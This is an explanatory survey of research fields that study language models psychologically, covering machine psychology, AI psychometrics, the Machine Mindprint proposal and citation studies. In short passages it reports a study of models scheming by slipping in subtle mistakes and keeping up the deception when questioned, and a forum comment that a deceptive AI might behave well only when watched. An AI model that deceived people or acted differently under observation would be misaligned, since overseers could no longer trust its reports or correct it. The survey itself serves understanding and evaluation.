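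A thin description of a language model is that it multiplies numbers and produces a probability for each token. This is true of everything the model writes, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller or why ChatGPT-4 avoids the trick questions. Hagendorff argued that the same is true of people, since we could describe a person's decision as activity in nerve cells but usually learn more by calling it a bias or a change of mind. He considered psychological terms justified if they help explain and predict what a model does, whether or not it has any experiences.

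Critics reply that the words imply more than the evidence supports. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that many claims about models' linguistic abilities rest on two unfounded assumptions: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. In their view, using language is a way of acting that involves a body, other people and something at stake, and language models have none of these. Saying that a model "understands" a story would then suggest a likeness to people that its answers can't establish. Ryle's example has the same difficulty, because "he winked" is the better description only if the boy meant to signal to his friend.

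The dispute comes up in ordinary research. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts a talk on how language models make medical decisions. A listener objected to the word "beliefs" because it isn't clear that models have beliefs as people do. The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. That is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't show that "beliefs" means the same thing for models and people.

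One way to judge a psychological term is by whether it leads to predictions that could fail. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski called GPT-3's tempting wrong answers "intuitive", but said they did not mean to equate its processes with human ones. If the term fits, making the model work through a problem should reduce these errors. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, the share of intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because the model often did the algebra badly.

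The term "intuition" was less useful for explaining ChatGPT-4's behavior. When ChatGPT-4 answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, the researchers credited it with "well developed intuitions", so they used intuition to explain both GPT-3's errors and ChatGPT-4's success. Psychologists also use intuition to explain both errors and successes in people, since an expert's first impression is often right. But an explanation that fits either result needs some independent sign of when intuition will help and when it will mislead. The researchers suggested practice on similar problems as that sign, and GPT-3's improvement after solved examples supports this.

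### The 2026 chapter

*The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (Yax and Palminteri, 2026) gives a more formal account of how to infer explanations from behavior. The chapter covers many of the same practical problems as the Hagendorff papers, including random variation, contamination and sensitivity to prompts, and takes a case study through the complete workflow. Its two main ideas are a Bayesian framework and the "umwelt" of a language model.

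Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability for each possible explanation and updates it as evidence comes in. For a strategy S that might have produced an answer, the rule is:

P(S | answer) = P(answer | S) · P(S) / Σ P(answer | S′) · P(S′), summed over every strategy S′ under consideration

The popcorn story illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to track Sam's beliefs or just repeat the label on the bag. In the original story, either strategy would produce "chocolate" with a probability of 0.95, so that answer doesn't change the odds, however impressive it looks. If the bag is transparent, the probability of "chocolate" should be only 0.05 for a model that tracks beliefs, but still 0.95 for one that repeats labels. If the model then outputs "chocolate", the probability that it tracks beliefs falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

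That conclusion is too strong if the model could have failed for another reason, such as the gap in common sense about containers that Pi and colleagues found. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs overlooks the transparency 40% of the time, and then answers as if the bag were opaque. Its probability of saying "chocolate" becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41, and the probability that the tested model tracks beliefs falls only to about 0.30. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, which draws on comparative research into animal and human minds, also explicitly includes such side factors in the calculation. Researchers still have to choose the starting probabilities, and two people who choose differently can still disagree after the same experiment, though they can see where they disagree.

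Yax and Palminteri's framework applies to any kind of system. It accounts for what is special about language models through the umwelt, a term the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used for the world as a particular animal perceives it. For example, a tick waiting on a branch responds to the smell and warmth of a passing mammal and to little else in the forest. A language model's umwelt is the way it perceives and interacts with the world. Yax and Palminteri argue that this should shape what researchers expect of a model and which tasks they give it.

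For instance, a model receives text as tokens, so a word may reach it as one or two units rather than as separate letters. Miscounting the letters in a word is therefore weak evidence that the model can't count. The umwelt can also make a task easier. GPT-3's choices in the spaceship game looked like planning, and may well have been, but its prompt contained a written record of earlier flights, which human players had to remember.

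## What is AI psychometrics, and why do different programs share the name?

"Psychometrics" can refer to the tests psychologists give people, or to the science of building such tests and checking that they work. Researchers who study AI have borrowed both. Some give a model an existing questionnaire and treat its answers as a measure of its personality or values. Others use the methods of test-building to identify a model's properties and write new tests for them. Both groups call their work psychometrics, so the name covers studies that have little in common.

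### Borrowing the tests

In January 2024, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, a mostly German team, named a new field centered on questionnaires in *AI Psychometrics*. They proposed using psychologists' inventories as "diagnostic tools" for language models. Miotto and colleagues had already given an OpenAI model a personality inventory in 2022, according to *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*. In August 2024, Hagendorff and colleagues moved machine psychology away from questionnaires.

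Pellert and colleagues reasoned that training text contains traces of its writers' personalities, values and biases, and that a model trained on it will pick up some of these traits, even if nobody intends it to. If a company uses the model to screen job applications, the traits could affect who gets an interview. Programs like ANALOGY had taken tests of intelligence, but Pellert and colleagues wanted to measure personality, values and attitudes. They wrote that models have such traits only "metaphorically speaking", and warned readers against treating models as people.

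They used relatives of the early language model BERT, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BART, rather than asking a chatbot to rate itself. These models can predict whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "a man is playing a guitar" implies "a man is playing an instrument". Zero-shot classification uses this ability to sort text into categories that the model was not trained on. Here the text was a questionnaire statement, and the categories were the possible replies, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The model computed the probability that the statement implied each reply. The researchers combined the results into a score for each trait, using the inventory's scoring rules.

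A simple way to turn such probabilities into a score is to average the replies, weighting each by its probability. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20 to the replies 1 to 5, its score for that statement is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.55. A model that assigned equal probability to all five replies would score 3. A score near the middle of the scale may therefore mean that the model has the trait to a moderate degree or that it has no leaning toward any reply.

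Pellert and colleagues left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because these models' answers vary at random and depend on the order of examples in the prompt. OpenAI could also change the models or filter their answers without telling anyone. Pellert and colleagues instead chose models that other researchers could download, which let others repeat the tests exactly, but their results didn't cover the chatbots most people were using.

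They tried five inventories:

| Inventory | What it measures in people | Results for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (44 statements) | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism | Six English-language models had similar profiles, with high agreeableness and low neuroticism |
| Short Dark Tetrad (28 statements) | Manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism | Most models scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on all four traits |
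| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (57 statements) | Basic values, such as achievement and benevolence | Most models scored low on most values |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | The importance of moral concerns such as loyalty and purity | Models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did |
| Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale | Beliefs about gender and sex | Models tended to disagree with statements affirming gender diversity |

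Pellert and colleagues took the dark tetrad scores as a sign that the models had no especially dark personality. People's scores cluster around 3, and only a few models stood out, such as DistilRoBERTa and BART with their high narcissism. But a score a little below 3 is also roughly what a model might get if it barely favored any answer over the others. The researchers checked that the models did not rate complete agreement and complete disagreement as equally likely, but they considered this only first evidence of consistency.

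The values questionnaire allowed a better test because it has male and female versions that differ only in their pronouns. DeBERTa scored noticeably higher on achievement in the male version, which suggests a gender bias even if we don't know what an achievement score means for a model. Most of the other differences between the versions were small.

Pellert and colleagues said that others still had to establish whether the tests were valid for models and whether the traits affected what models do. Later papers have been more skeptical. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which Pellert's co-author Markus Strohmaier helped write, concludes that tests made for people need adapting before they are used on models. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues tested 244 models to see whether Big Five inventories suit them. *Apparent Psychological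 Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) concludes that the profiles result largely from how they are measured.

### Borrowing the methods

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, wanted to identify and measure the constructs in AI systems, "be they human-like or not". They contrasted this with studies that assume a model has human traits and give it a human test. They also called for evaluation to move from tasks to constructs. Their co-author Hernández-Orallo had made a similar distinction in 2014, between testing for tasks and testing for abilities.

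Their procedure has three stages, which they illustrate with a medical assistant. Researchers first look for constructs that could explain how well the assistant does its work. They can ask experts, who might suggest communication skills and clinical reasoning. They can also collect results on many tasks and use factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying properties behind scores that rise and fall together. Next, they write test items that depend on communication skills and not on something irrelevant, such as spatial reasoning. Finally, they check that the scores are consistent and predict something useful, such as user satisfaction.

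A construct that matters little in people may matter a great deal in a model. Wang and colleagues give the example of confabulation, in which someone with a condition such as Alzheimer's disease produces false memories without meaning to deceive. Few people do this, so there is little reason for a personality inventory for the general public to cover it. Language models often make things up, so a similar construct might explain much of their behavior. Other constructs would need a new definition. Emotional intelligence in people includes awareness of one's own emotions, but Wang and colleagues would limit it in AI systems to the ability to recognize, understand and respond to others' emotions.

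Contreras's questionnaire about refusals and disclaimers is a test of this kind. Its scores didn't match people's ratings of the models' behavior, so psychometric methods don't guarantee a valid test. But comparing scores with such ratings is part of those methods, and a researcher who only reported the models' scores would have missed the problem.

These methods also need many test-takers who differ from each other. A researcher studying people can recruit a few hundred volunteers. For language models, researchers can test many models, as Contreras did, or test one model many times, and the two approaches answer different questions. Testing many models can show whether guarded models also tend to be wordy, but researchers need to test a particular model many times to learn whether it becomes wordier when it is being guarded.

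A 2026 paper by Li, Lin and colleagues, also titled *AI Psychometrics*, shows how hard it can be to get varied answers from one model. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, such as "It is easy to understand product recommendations." Raising the temperature did not vary the answers enough for their statistics, so they started each run with a random answer to a random statement, then had the model answer the remaining statements one by one with all the previous answers in its prompt.

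Li and colleagues found that the answers generally met their criteria for validity, such as agreement between answers to statements about the same construct, although Llama 2 fell short on one criterion. But the models don't shop on Amazon, and each run started from an opinion that the researchers had picked at random. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a model can continue a survey as a consistent shopper would than of any attitude the model holds. Li and colleagues were in fact interested in "psychological reasoning", the ability to understand and predict people's thoughts and behavior.

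Li and colleagues cite both Pellert and Wang for the term "AI psychometrics", even though the two disagree about using human tests. Li's definition also includes experiments, interviews and observation of behavior, so it would cover most of machine psychology.

### A review that covers both

Ye and colleagues call the field "LLM psychometrics" in a review that first appeared in 2025 and was last updated in March 2026. They define it as the use of psychometric "instruments, theories, and principles" to evaluate, understand and improve language models. The instruments include Pellert's inventories, and the theories and principles include the methods that Wang and colleagues recommend. The review also covers work on changing models, for example by adjusting the personality they display.

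Ye and colleagues include a study only if it treats the model as the test-taker and uses psychometric approaches or principles. They exclude studies that focus only on performance scores. For example, a paper ranking ten models by their marks on a mathematics exam would not qualify, but one using the exam to separate reasoning from reading comprehension might. Studies that only give a model a questionnaire and report its scores do qualify, but Ye and colleagues think they have limited scientific value. They expect good studies also to check whether the scores stay stable when the prompt changes and whether the answers fit together as the theory behind the test predicts.

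Ye and colleagues divide the constructs into two groups. Personality constructs describe what someone typically does or prefers. They are personality traits, values, morality, and attitudes and opinions. Cognitive constructs describe how well or how quickly someone performs, and for these the review uses the four research areas from Hagendorff and colleagues' 2024 paper. LLM psychometrics therefore includes both experiments like the Linda problem and the personality tests that machine psychology had dropped.

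The review also suggests that human-written text is only one source of a model's apparent personality. Early models such as GPT-3 scored above human averages on dark traits. Newer models usually score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training that favors safe and helpful answers. Pellert and colleagues mainly discussed what models absorb from human writing, but also mentioned later training as a possible influence. For today's chatbots, questionnaire results may reflect how a company wanted its product to sound more than they reflect the people whose writing it learned from.

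Some constructs may make no sense for models. Ye and colleagues cite researchers who reject emotional variability as a construct because language models lack the biology behind emotions. Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern of responses that psychometric methods can measure. By this definition, calling a model agreeable means that it regularly gives agreeable answers.

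This definition describes behavior without explaining it, and psychologists usually want a construct to do both. Ye and colleagues themselves write that psychometrics treats a trait as the cause of a person's answers. If agreeableness is just the pattern of agreeable answers, it can't also cause them. The pattern can still help predict behavior, since a model that gives in to users about history may also do so about medicine. But to find out why the model gives in, researchers need further evidence, such as an experiment that separates possible causes.

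### Machine psychometrics and the Mindprint

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, May 2026) proposes using psychometric methods to decide how far to trust an AI system, but reports no measurements of any system. Both authors work at Evolutionairy AI, a company in Toronto.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want researchers to avoid two errors. "Artificial Mind Blindness" means ignoring psychological patterns in a system because it isn't biological, as when someone says that a chatbot is only statistics, so there is no point in testing whether it gives in to pressure. "Artificial Mind Projection" means inferring a human-like inner life from fluent language, as when a user decides that a chatbot must care because it writes kindly. They argue that researchers can measure how a system behaves without first settling whether it is conscious.

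They compare a chatbot's emotional language to acting. An audience can be moved by a play without asking whether the actors feel grief. Theatergoers know they are watching a performance, but a lonely or grieving person may not see a chatbot's language as one. The authors would therefore assess whether a system's warmth suits the situation and whether it misleads the user or encourages dependence.

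This is one of eight dimensions of the "Machine Mindprint", their name for a profile of a system's behavior:

| Dimension | What researchers would check |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
| Source integrity | Whether it distinguishes what a source says from what it has inferred or made up |
| Suggestibility resistance | Whether it keeps a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one |
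| Context stability | Whether it sticks to earlier facts and limits, and describes its own abilities consistently |
| Expressive alignment | Whether its emotional tone is suitable and honest |
| Tool integrity | Whether it uses the right software tools and admits when one fails |
| Drift monitoring | Whether the other results change after an update or in a new setting |
| Distributional grounding | Whether word-frequency patterns in its output resemble those of text based on evidence |

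The list mixes different kinds of items. Drift monitoring tracks changes in the other seven dimensions, so it is not really a disposition. Distributional grounding relies on a technique from an earlier paper by the same two authors. It is also unclear whether the remaining dimensions are separate. A system that invents sources may be equally likely to invent the results of a failed web search, so source integrity and tool integrity could be one construct. Factor analysis could help settle this, but only with data from many systems.

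The paper's treatment of made-up answers shows what a profile could add to a score. It uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells a real signal from noise (sensitivity) and how readily they report a signal (criterion). Suppose a test mixes questions that a model has enough evidence to answer with questions that it should decline. H is the share of answerable questions it answers, and F is the share of unanswerable ones it answers anyway. The standard formulas are:

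Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The following numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions it answers (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Unanswerable questions it answers (F) | 40% | 10% |
| Right decisions, with equal numbers of each question | 75% | 75% |
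| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.51 | 0.51 |

The two models make the right decision equally often and are equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart, but Model A answers too readily and Model B declines to answer too often. A hospital might prefer B, and someone looking for story ideas might prefer A. The percentage of right decisions would not help either user choose.

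Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin's "Trust Protocol" describes how to get from such measurements to a decision. Testers would give a system a set of tasks and vary the wording, the order of the evidence and the pressure from the user. They would repeat the tests to check whether the results were reliable, then weight the dimensions according to the job. A medical assistant that is bad at admitting uncertainty might fail even if it has an excellent bedside manner. The outcome could be to approve, supervise, restrict or reject the system. Testers would repeat the process after the system changed, and each profile would state the model version, the test conditions and an expiry date.

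A good profile doesn't guarantee that every answer is good, so a proposed "Trust Engine" would check individual outputs before anyone acts on them. It might, for instance, block a payment or send a doubtful medical answer to a person for review.

The proposal relies on tests of behavior and treats what a model says about itself as one more output to check. This makes sense given Contreras's results. But the paper doesn't show that a Mindprint would predict failures in real use better than existing tests do. So far the Mindprint is a list of things that seem worth measuring, and someone still has to build the tests and try them on actual systems.

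### When the computer does the measuring

"Computational psychometrics" means using computers to measure people, rather than to test AI. von Davier (2017) defines it as a blend of machine learning and data mining, the mathematics of random processes, and traditional psychometrics, used to measure hidden abilities in real time. For example, when several students solve a problem together online, the software can record each student's actions as well as the group's final answer, and estimate their abilities while they work. Li and colleagues give the example of using eye-tracking to measure emotional intelligence.

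Language models can also serve as the measuring instrument. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reviews ways to assess people's psychological states by having a model talk to them or analyze what they have written.

*Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) is harder to classify. It gives models invented personas and has them produce a psychometric score and a written explanation of it. It tests whether the explanation can be used to predict the score, which could matter for judging people's psychology from their writing. It also compares how different models express the same psychological profile, which is a question about the models.

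## Who uses which name, and does the choice matter?

Most of the research on how AI systems behave goes by one of four names. The people who use these names come from different disciplines and tend to trust different kinds of evidence.

| Name | Systems covered | Model discipline | Typical evidence | Home community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine behavior | AI systems of every kind, alone, in groups or together with people | Ethology, the study of animal behavior | Observations of systems in use, and experiments on them | Behavioral scientists, economists and computer scientists |
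| Machine psychology | Language models | Experimental psychology | Answers to controlled variations of a task | Cognitive scientists and AI researchers |
| AI psychometrics | Mostly language models | Test theory, the science of building and checking tests | Scores on questionnaires and tests | Psychometricians, social scientists and AI researchers |
| LLM psychology | Language models, especially chatbots | Fieldwork on animals | Long, open-ended conversations, then small changes to the prompt | The online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum |

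Authors often use the names interchangeably. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) treats "machine psychology" and "AI psychology" as one emerging field and cites both Hagendorff's and Rahwan's papers for it. New names also keep appearing, such as the one in the title of *AI Behavioral Science* (2025).

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin present their "machine psychometrics" as an extension of comparative psychology, which studies how different species perceive, learn and solve problems. Unlike most animals, a chatbot can explain itself in human language, and its maker can change its apparent character with new instructions or safety training. They would therefore test a model together with the tools, instructions and interface through which people use it.

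### Names from outside the journals

Some of the interest in models' psychology came from people worried about the dangers of advanced AI, who mostly wrote on forums. In May 2022, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research published *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, which compared interpretability, the study of a network's internals, to neuroscience. Shlegeris wanted more people to do the equivalent of psychology and work out how models function from their behavior alone.

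Shlegeris advised spending a lot of time writing with a model and learning its quirks. He also recommended small tests, such as seeing how models of different sizes complete "Grass is green, egg yolk is". Editing a passage and watching how the predictions change could show whether a model makes sense of the text or relies on a shortcut. Finally, he suggested searching for ordinary-looking text that makes a model behave very strangely.

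He thought someone who knows a model well could suggest behaviors for interpretability researchers to explain, or find inputs that lead the model to misbehave so that developers can train it not to. He also thought "AI psychologist" might become an important occupation.

Readers on LessWrong raised some good objections. One asked whether knowledge of one model would carry over to the next. Someone guessed in reply that some would, because models that predict English equally well have probably learned similar things about it. Another reader expected knowledge of particular models to be useless within months or years. Many of GPT-3's biases later disappeared, which supports this view. A third reader pointed out that a deceptive AI might behave well whenever anyone was watching, so observing it might not reveal the deception.

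It is also hard to tell whether an investigator's feel for a model is accurate. One reader proposed that investigators test this by predicting what share of a model's answers to a prompt will have some property, then collecting many answers and counting how many do. Shlegeris liked the idea but was more interested in simpler questions, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens back than from 50.

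The name "LLM psychology" comes from *Large Language Model Psychology*, a series of posts that grew out of a training program for AI safety researchers. Its essay *Studying The Alien Mind* (2023), by Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues, argues that research on models needs fieldwork as well as experiments. Even a well-controlled experiment may describe only laboratory conditions. By living near chimpanzees for years, Jane Goodall learned that they use tools. L. David Mech, who had helped spread the idea of the "alpha wolf", later found that wild wolves lack the dominance hierarchies seen in captive ones.

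A person studying a model can also return to the exact moment before a behavior and change one detail, which Goodall could not do. Suppose a chatbot gives illegal advice that its training should have prevented. The researcher can rerun the conversation with a different location, a less urgent tone or a shorter request, and see which change makes the chatbot refuse. In a single session, this can narrow down what a larger experiment should test.

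Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues also want tests that suit the subject. Other primates are excellent at recognizing faces of their own species, but scientists once believed humans were uniquely good at recognizing faces because they had tested other primates mostly on human ones. Similarly, a question about gun rights may be a poor test of a language model. The prompt can lead the model to write as almost any character, so the answer may reveal more about the character the wording suggested than about the model.

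Academic researchers would object to treating open-ended observation as proof, because an observer who is just exploring has no hypothesis or control conditions. Familiarity with the subject may not help much either, since the owner of Clever Hans sincerely believed in the horse's abilities, according to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are*. A chatbot could pick up cues as Hans did, because it receives every word its questioner types, including any hints about the expected answer. Readers of a striking conversation also can't tell how many dull ones the observer left out.

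These objections matter less if the observations only supply ideas for experiments, which is mainly how Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues want to use them. They don't aim for rigor in the series and hope to "spark a wave of fresh excitement". But forum writers don't always go on to run the experiments. In *AI Psychology*, the LessWrong page that collects posts on the subject, Keltan and habryka define the subject only as trying to understand AI systems from the top down. The collection includes a long post on how Claude Opus 4.5 describes its experience of various concepts, the kind of self-report that Hagendorff and colleagues came to distrust.

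### A much wider label

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *The Psychological Science of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a name for all research that looks at AI from the perspective of psychology. They divide it into four areas:

- using psychology to design AI, as when human mental shortcuts inspire an algorithm
- the psychology of people who use AI
- using AI to examine psychological processes, in machines or in people
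- using AI to improve psychologists' methods, for example by replacing human participants with chatbots

Machine psychology and machine behavior make up half of Yan and Zhang's third area. The other half uses models such as CENTAUR, which was trained on human responses, to understand people. By contrast, an initial search found about 3,374 journal articles on the psychology of using AI. Yan and Zhang chose the long name because other authors already use "psychology of AI" for one or two of the areas.

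Such a map could help a psychologist see how a study of trust in chatbots relates to a study of people's willingness to use them. But the areas differ in what they study, and therefore in their main difficulties. Yan and Zhang describe nine experiments in which people were reluctant to choose medical AI even when it clearly performed better than human providers, partly because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. The researchers could use ordinary psychological methods because they were studying people. Someone who gives a model a questionnaire first has to ask whether the questions measure anything in a model at all. Using one label for both kinds of study makes this difference easy to miss.

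Someone looking for work on how models behave would have to search two of Yan and Zhang's categories, the effects of AI use and the psychology of AI itself. A 2024 study tested six language models for scheming, such as slipping subtle mistakes into their answers and keeping up the deception when questioned. Its subjects were models, but Yan and Zhang file it under the effects of AI use. The psychology of AI itself, meanwhile, includes research on how people's gender biases combine with those of AI in hiring.

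### What AI researchers take from psychology

*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined what AI researchers cite, using 25,843 papers from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract. About a quarter of those, 1,006 papers, cited at least one psychology paper, and together they cited 2,544 psychology papers.

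A paper counted as psychology only if Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, listed it under psychology and not under computer science. This rule probably excluded much of machine psychology, which often belongs to both fields. Software then grouped papers with similar titles and abstracts. GPT-4o summarized the groups, and people used the summaries to name each group.

The AI papers drew most on two of the six psychology groups. One combined psychometrics with research on judgment and decision-making, and the other covered the neural and cognitive mechanisms of learning and creativity. The papers drew least on education and clinical psychology. Among individual theories, dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick intuition from slow deliberation, had the most citations, with 434. Theory of mind had 309, and research on heuristics and biases had 210.

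But a citation to psychology often has little to do with the psychology of models. The two most-cited papers on the list give formulas for how well people agree when they sort things into categories, which AI researchers need when several people label the same data. The third is about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, a question much closer to machine psychology.

The agreement formulas also affect the count for classical test theory, which had 145 citations. This theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

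X = T + E

If a model's true score on a test is 70 and it gets 74 on one attempt, the error is 4 points. Jiang and colleagues connect the formulas for labeler agreement to this theory of true scores and error, so a paper that only checks whether its human labelers agree can count toward the total. They note that many AI evaluations implicitly follow the theory by averaging over many questions, but few estimate the error.

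Citations to psychology began to rise around March 2023, jumped around July and slowed by late 2024. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the release of GPT-4 and then of Llama 2, which researchers could download and modify, may explain the timing. A simpler explanation for the July jump may be that two of the seven venues held their conferences that month. Some of the increase could also reflect the growing number of papers about language models.

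Jiang and colleagues then examined how AI papers use research on theory of mind and found four kinds of misuse. One is treating different tests as the same. In the Sally-Anne task, a child has to predict where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. In the ice cream van task, the child has to say what one character thinks another character believes. Psychologists distinguish the two because the second requires reasoning about a belief about a belief, but some AI papers simply call both "theory of mind tasks".

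Another misuse is to cite only famous papers. A researcher who wants to know how a model's abilities develop during training might learn more from a 2004 study by Wellman and Liu, who arranged tasks in the order children master them, than from the well-known paper on chimpanzees.

Some AI researchers also misread their sources. They cite studies of brain activity to support claims about social behavior, or present infants' eye movements as proof of an early theory of mind, though psychologists still dispute what those movements mean. Finally, AI researchers often rely on other AI papers' summaries of psychology instead of the originals, so a misreading can spread from paper to paper until it looks like common knowledge.

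These problems are plausible, but it is hard to say how common they are. Jiang and colleagues studied misuse in only one topic and did not count the cases. Their sample also leaves out human-computer interaction conferences and journals such as *Nature*, where Rahwan and colleagues published their proposal.

### The case for a shared name and the case against

The habit of relying on summaries is a reason to want a shared name. If related studies were easier to find, an AI researcher planning a theory-of-mind test might come across the psychologists' criticisms of it before running it. Some work already crosses between the names. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), for instance, cites Pellert and colleagues' paper on AI psychometrics as well as a paper titled *Is machine psychology here?*

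A shared name could also bring shared standards, but the evidence for this is weaker. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) describes machine psychology much as Hagendorff and colleagues do. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) also takes the name from their 2024 paper, but its tools include the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures and an examiner interprets them. This test is far from the controlled experiments Hagendorff and colleagues asked for, so the paper seems to have adopted the name without all of the standards.

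The main argument against psychological names is that they make it easy to assume what researchers still have to show. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, uses deception as an example. To deceive someone, a model must give false information while internally representing the truth. If an experiment shows only that the information was false, the model may simply be wrong, and calling its behavior deception would overstate the result.

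In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured how often researchers describe models in human terms. They hid the system's name in each sentence and had the language model RoBERTa predict the missing word. They counted a sentence as anthropomorphic if "he" and "she" together were more probable than "it". Among abstracts about language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

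Some of these sentences may be harmless shorthand, so the share of papers that made a mistake may be lower than 48%. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about how human comparisons limit research. For example, people often reason in words, so researchers had models write out their reasoning step by step, which improved the answers. But the comparison could also have kept them from trying other methods, such as letting a model pass along its intermediate results as numbers instead of words. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to keep the useful comparisons and also explore approaches that don't depend on them.

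Mahzarin Banaji's work shows both the value and the risk of using psychological terms for language models. Banaji, the Harvard psychologist who co-coined "implicit bias", calls her research on these models "machine cognition". The Association for Psychological Science describes it in *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*. She and two colleagues asked versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to pair the names of AI models with positive or negative words. The models consistently paired their own names with words like "peace" and competitors' names with words like "hate", which the researchers called "self-love".

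The web version of GPT includes a line telling the model what it is. When the researchers used GPT through its programming interface, which lacked that line, its preference for itself vanished. The preference returned when they added the line. When they told a model that it was a different model, it preferred that one instead. The results show a preference for whichever name the model was given as its own, though the idea of "self-love" did lead to a good experiment. The researchers stress that they found no evidence of humanlike sentience.

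Banaji drew a bolder conclusion from an earlier exchange. In 2023 she had someone ask ChatGPT about its implicit biases, and it answered, "I am a white male." A month later it replied that it had no biases except any inherited from its training data. She took the change as a sign that developers were building a machine with hidden thoughts beneath a more acceptable public layer. That may be true, but two answers are too few to show it, because OpenAI could have changed the model or ChatGPT could have given a different answer by chance.

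Some researchers defend human comparisons. A 2026 article from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommends anthropomorphic reasoning about "AI psychology", based on a theory that much of a chatbot's behavior comes from a persona, the Assistant. The article leaves open whether there are also sources of agency outside that persona, where human comparisons might be misleading.

Another problem with borrowing from psychology is that the field has not resolved its own problems. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the combination of current AI hype and psychology's various crises as a "perfect storm". According to the article, psychology has a history of weak theory and has neglected computational and formal skills. Giving AI research a psychological name would not fix either weakness.

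The field's name probably matters less than the names given to its findings, because calling a result "deception" or "self-love" is a specific claim that the experiment has to support.

### Institutes and meetings

Machine behavior has the clearest institutional home. Rahwan moved from MIT to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, which hosted a Machine+Behavior conference in April 2024. He and two colleagues organized another for May 2026. The call for posters for the Machine+Behavior Conference (2026) describes the *Nature* paper as setting the stage. The conference's topics include experiments on AI behavior, economics, and the joint cultural evolution of people and AI, so it covers much more than psychological tests of language models.

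The other names have less support. The European Association of Personality Psychology funded *Bridging Psychology and AI* (2025), a two-day meeting in Berlin on human and machine personality. One of its two main questions was how personality psychology can inform evaluations of AI, and its main goal was to plan an article. *Machine Psychology as a Complex System*, planned for 2024, used Hagendorff's term "machine psychology" and was meant for complexity scientists and others interested in language models "as cognitive agents".

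Many psychologists study models without using any of these names. At the 2026 APS convention in Barcelona, the program for the plenary panel on AI and language models listed talks on the collective behavior of AI agents and on how AI sees people. Another speaker, Boyd (2026), planned to ask in *Shaping the Machines Shaping Ourselves* how psychology can help steer what language models become. A session on bias in language models came under "Digital Life & Emerging Technology in Psychology". *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), at the machine learning conference ICML, covered related questions about knowledge and agency.

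A meeting with a psychological title may be about people rather than models. The discussion at the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI EASP Preconference* was about how AI use affects people and society, including loneliness and productivity.

Most of this evidence comes from programs and announcements, which show what organizers planned but not how many people came or whether they kept working together. Counts of dedicated jobs, courses and grants would be better evidence of whether a field exists. Banaji's Harvard course, "Ghosts in the Machine's Mind", is one small sign that it does, since it quickly attracted students from several disciplines, including computer science. She sees access as a bigger obstacle, because five or six companies control the leading models and most researchers can't look inside them.

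## How does diagnosing a construct differ from benchmarking performance?

Researchers who test AI systems psychologically often contrast their work with benchmarking. They say benchmarks help people compare and improve systems, while psychological tests help people understand why systems behave as they do.

Rahwan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods for maximizing performance are "not optimal for conducting scientific observation" of AI systems. Hagendorff wrote in 2023 that machine psychology is "not primarily interested in increasing an LLM's performance". In the 2024 version of that paper, Hagendorff and colleagues added that the field looks instead for the constructs behind a model's answers.

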